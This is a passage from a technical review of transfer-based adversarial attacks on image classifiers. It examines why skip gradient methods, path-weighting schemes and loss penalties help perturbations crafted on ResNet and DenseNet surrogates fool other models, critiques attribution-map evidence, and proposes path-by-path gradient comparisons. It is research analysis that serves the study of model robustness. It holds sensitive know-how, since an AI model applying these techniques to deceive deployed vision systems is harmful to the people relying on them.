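| DenseNet-201 | 48.9 | 69.9 | 79.2 | 85.5 |

The penalty eliminates 38 to 48% of failures when added to PGD. When added to SGM, it eliminates only 17 to 19% with the ResNet surrogates and 30 to 35% with the DenseNets. This suggests that the penalty and SGM partly do the same thing, especially on ResNets. Momentum and random resizing overlap with SGM much less, since adding SGM to either eliminated nearly half of the remaining failures. The penalty's smaller effect on SGM could also arise because the images on which SGM fails are harder.

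Perturbations made with the penalty alone, without trying to raise the loss, still fooled other models at a moderate rate. The researchers suggest that these perturbations damage the patterns the network uses to classify the image. If so, the penalty may do more than make an ordinary attack less specific to its surrogate, and the penalty's success is weaker evidence that interactions are the main cause of poor transfer. A more direct test would measure $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ for SGM perturbations of equal size at several values of γ.

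### Detail specific to the surrogate

Xu and colleagues describe SGM, linear backpropagation and their own PAS as ways to keep an attack from overfitting the surrogate. By extension, long paths may carry more detail specific to one trained network. A path through ten modules multiplies ten matrices of derivatives, each of which depends on the network's learned weights and on the image. Weakening the path, or averaging over many variants of it, would then remove detail of little use against other models.

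The overfitting explanation fits many of the earlier results. Iterated attacks fool the surrogate on nearly every image but transfer poorly, the best γ depends much more on the surrogate than on the target, and both ghost networks and RaPA gain from averaging. But the explanation is circular if "overfitting" only means that an attack works on the surrogate and fails elsewhere, so it needs a testable prediction.

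One such prediction is that if long paths carry information specific to the surrogate, an attack that gives them extra weight should still work well on the surrogate, even with a small perturbation budget, but transfer poorly. If the attack also fails on the surrogate, the gradient on long paths is a poor guide over steps of that size. Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment is weak evidence for the second outcome. They report that success dropped more sharply whenever the gradient came through a module instead of a skip connection, and they seem to mean success on the surrogate as well as on VGG19.

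SGM's effect on single-step attacks supports the same conclusion, since it raised their success on the surrogate about as much as on other models. If SGM only replaced surrogate-specific detail with shared information, success on the surrogate should have stayed the same or fallen.

PAS transferred poorly with random weights, so making a gradient less faithful to the surrogate is not enough by itself for good transfer. However, that test did not isolate the effect of path length.

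Testing transfer to a separately trained model with the surrogate's architecture would help show whether the detail specific to the surrogate comes from its weights or its architecture. If long paths mainly carry detail from one set of learned weights, SGM should improve transfer to this model about as much as to other architectures. If the detail comes from the architecture, the improvement should be much smaller. It would seriously weaken the explanation if long paths agreed with other models' gradients as well as short paths do, relative to the size of their contributions.

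### What the attribution maps show

Researchers have also used attribution maps to explain these attacks. An attribution map colours each pixel by its influence on a model's output. The published maps seem to support different explanations.

Wang, Mo and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image. They first mapped four images on two ResNets and two DenseNets, and found that the networks relied on different parts of the same image. They suggest that this helps explain why ordinary adversarial examples transfer poorly. They then made maps for DenseNet-121 at different values of γ. As γ fell, the highlighted areas spread from a few small spots to more of the image, and the researchers concluded that SGM replaces local features with more global ones. (The caption to these maps mentions decaying the gradient from skip connections, but SGM decays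 the gradient from the residual modules.)

They also measured how confident a ResNet-50 remained in the correct class after the attack. These are the results in percent for the four images, averaged over five runs:

| Image | γ = 1 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 16.84 | 3.62 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| (b) | 19.71 | 10.79 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| (c) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| (d) | 41.35 | 11.46 | 0.003 | 0.00006 |

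Confidence falls for all four images, which confirms that SGM makes these attacks transfer better. But the fall in confidence doesn't measure how global the features are, so the link between broader maps and better transfer rests on visual inspection of the maps for four images.

The maps could also become broader for a simpler reason. DenseNet-121 averages its final features over all positions, so the gradient coming back through this step is the same at every position. ReLUs, modules and other operations then make it stronger in some places than in others. Weakening the modules removes part of this variation, so the maps should broaden whether or not the remaining directions are shared with other models.

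Xu and colleagues found a different pattern. They used integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients at a series of images between a blank baseline and the real image. For pixel $i$ of image $x$, with baseline $b$ and $s$ steps, the attribution is approximately

$$(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

When PAS chooses the weights, the maps highlight the object more and the background less. Xu and colleagues conclude that PAS makes the surrogate focus on the object, and they think attacks on the object transfer better.

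However, neither PAS nor SGM changes the surrogate's forward pass, so the surrogate still uses the image in the same way. The maps show where the modified gradient would change the image, not which parts the network relies on. With unmodified gradients and enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and for the baseline. With modified gradients they generally don't, which makes the maps harder to interpret. If the baseline is black, dark pixels also get little weight, whatever their gradient.

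Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give a clearer example of better transfer alongside different maps. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, using an attack that follows integrated gradients. Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy on adversarial examples from the ordinary surrogates and 13.2% on those from the adversarially trained surrogates. Ordinary targets averaged 32.9% and 26.6%, respectively. The maps for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 tended to have more semantic content than those for an ordinary one.

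In this case the maps show a real difference between two trained networks. Awad and colleagues attribute the better transfer to features that adversarially trained models share. This makes it more plausible that attacking meaningful parts of an image helps transfer. But adversarial training also changes a network in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't involve short paths.

The information can be low-level, global and object-focused at once. "Low-level" describes how simple a pattern is, "global" describes how widely the attack spreads, and "object-focused" describes where it falls. For example, an attack on a picture of an apple could change fine textures all over the apple and leave the background mostly alone, while an ordinary attack might concentrate on the stem. The descriptions conflict only if "global" means the attack also spreads into the background.

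Wang, Mo and colleagues do not separate these meanings clearly. They describe the features in their maps as global, but elsewhere they attribute the best γ for Inception-v3 to the need to keep low-level signals on its shorter paths. Xu and colleagues used another mapping method and modified the convolutions as well as the residual modules, so the two sets of maps are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would apply both mapping methods to both attacks with the same surrogate. It could then measure how much of the gradient falls inside the object's outline, how evenly the gradient spreads, and how much of it is fine detail.

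### Comparing gradients path by path

Success rates and maps give only indirect evidence about which paths carry shared directions. A more direct method would compare each path's part of the surrogate's gradient with another model's gradient. In earlier measurements, the whole gradients of separately trained models were almost orthogonal, but these measurements did not split the gradients by path. Wang, Mo and colleagues do not report a comparison by path either.

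Let $G_k$ be the sum of the surrogate's gradients on all paths through $k$ modules, as before, and let $h$ be the target's gradient. The cosine between them,

$$c_k = \frac{\langle G_k,\, h\rangle}{\lVert G_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert},$$

measures how closely paths of each length agree with the target. If the different $G_k$ are orthogonal to one another, the combination most closely aligned with $h$ gives each one a weight proportional to $c_k/\lVert G_k\rVert$. Weakening long paths therefore helps if this ratio falls as paths get longer. SGM's weights would be ideal if the ratio fell by a factor of γ with each extra module.

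Suppose, for example, that short and long paths contribute equally large, orthogonal gradients, and that their cosines with the target's gradient are 0.10 and 0.02. The ordinary gradient is their sum and has a cosine of 0.085. Removing the long paths raises the cosine to 0.100, but keeping them at a weight of 0.2 raises it to 0.102. Strong decay can therefore work better than complete removal even if long paths contain very little shared information. If the two cosines were equal, any decay would reduce the alignment.

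The measurement would not take much computation. Starting at the last block, a researcher can keep a separate gradient for each number of modules passed so far, and at every block send each gradient back once through the module and once along the skip connection. A network with 16 blocks needs 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 backward passes through single modules, compared with 16 in ordinary backpropagation. Replacing $k$ with the position of the module would test the low-level explanation in the same way.

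An attack uses the sign of the combined gradient, so the study should also measure how well that sign agrees with the sign of $h$, giving more weight to pixels where $h$ is large. It should repeat the comparison at later steps of the attack, because the gradients on the clean image determine only the first step. Including a second trained copy of the surrogate among the targets would show whether any agreement on short paths extends beyond one architecture.
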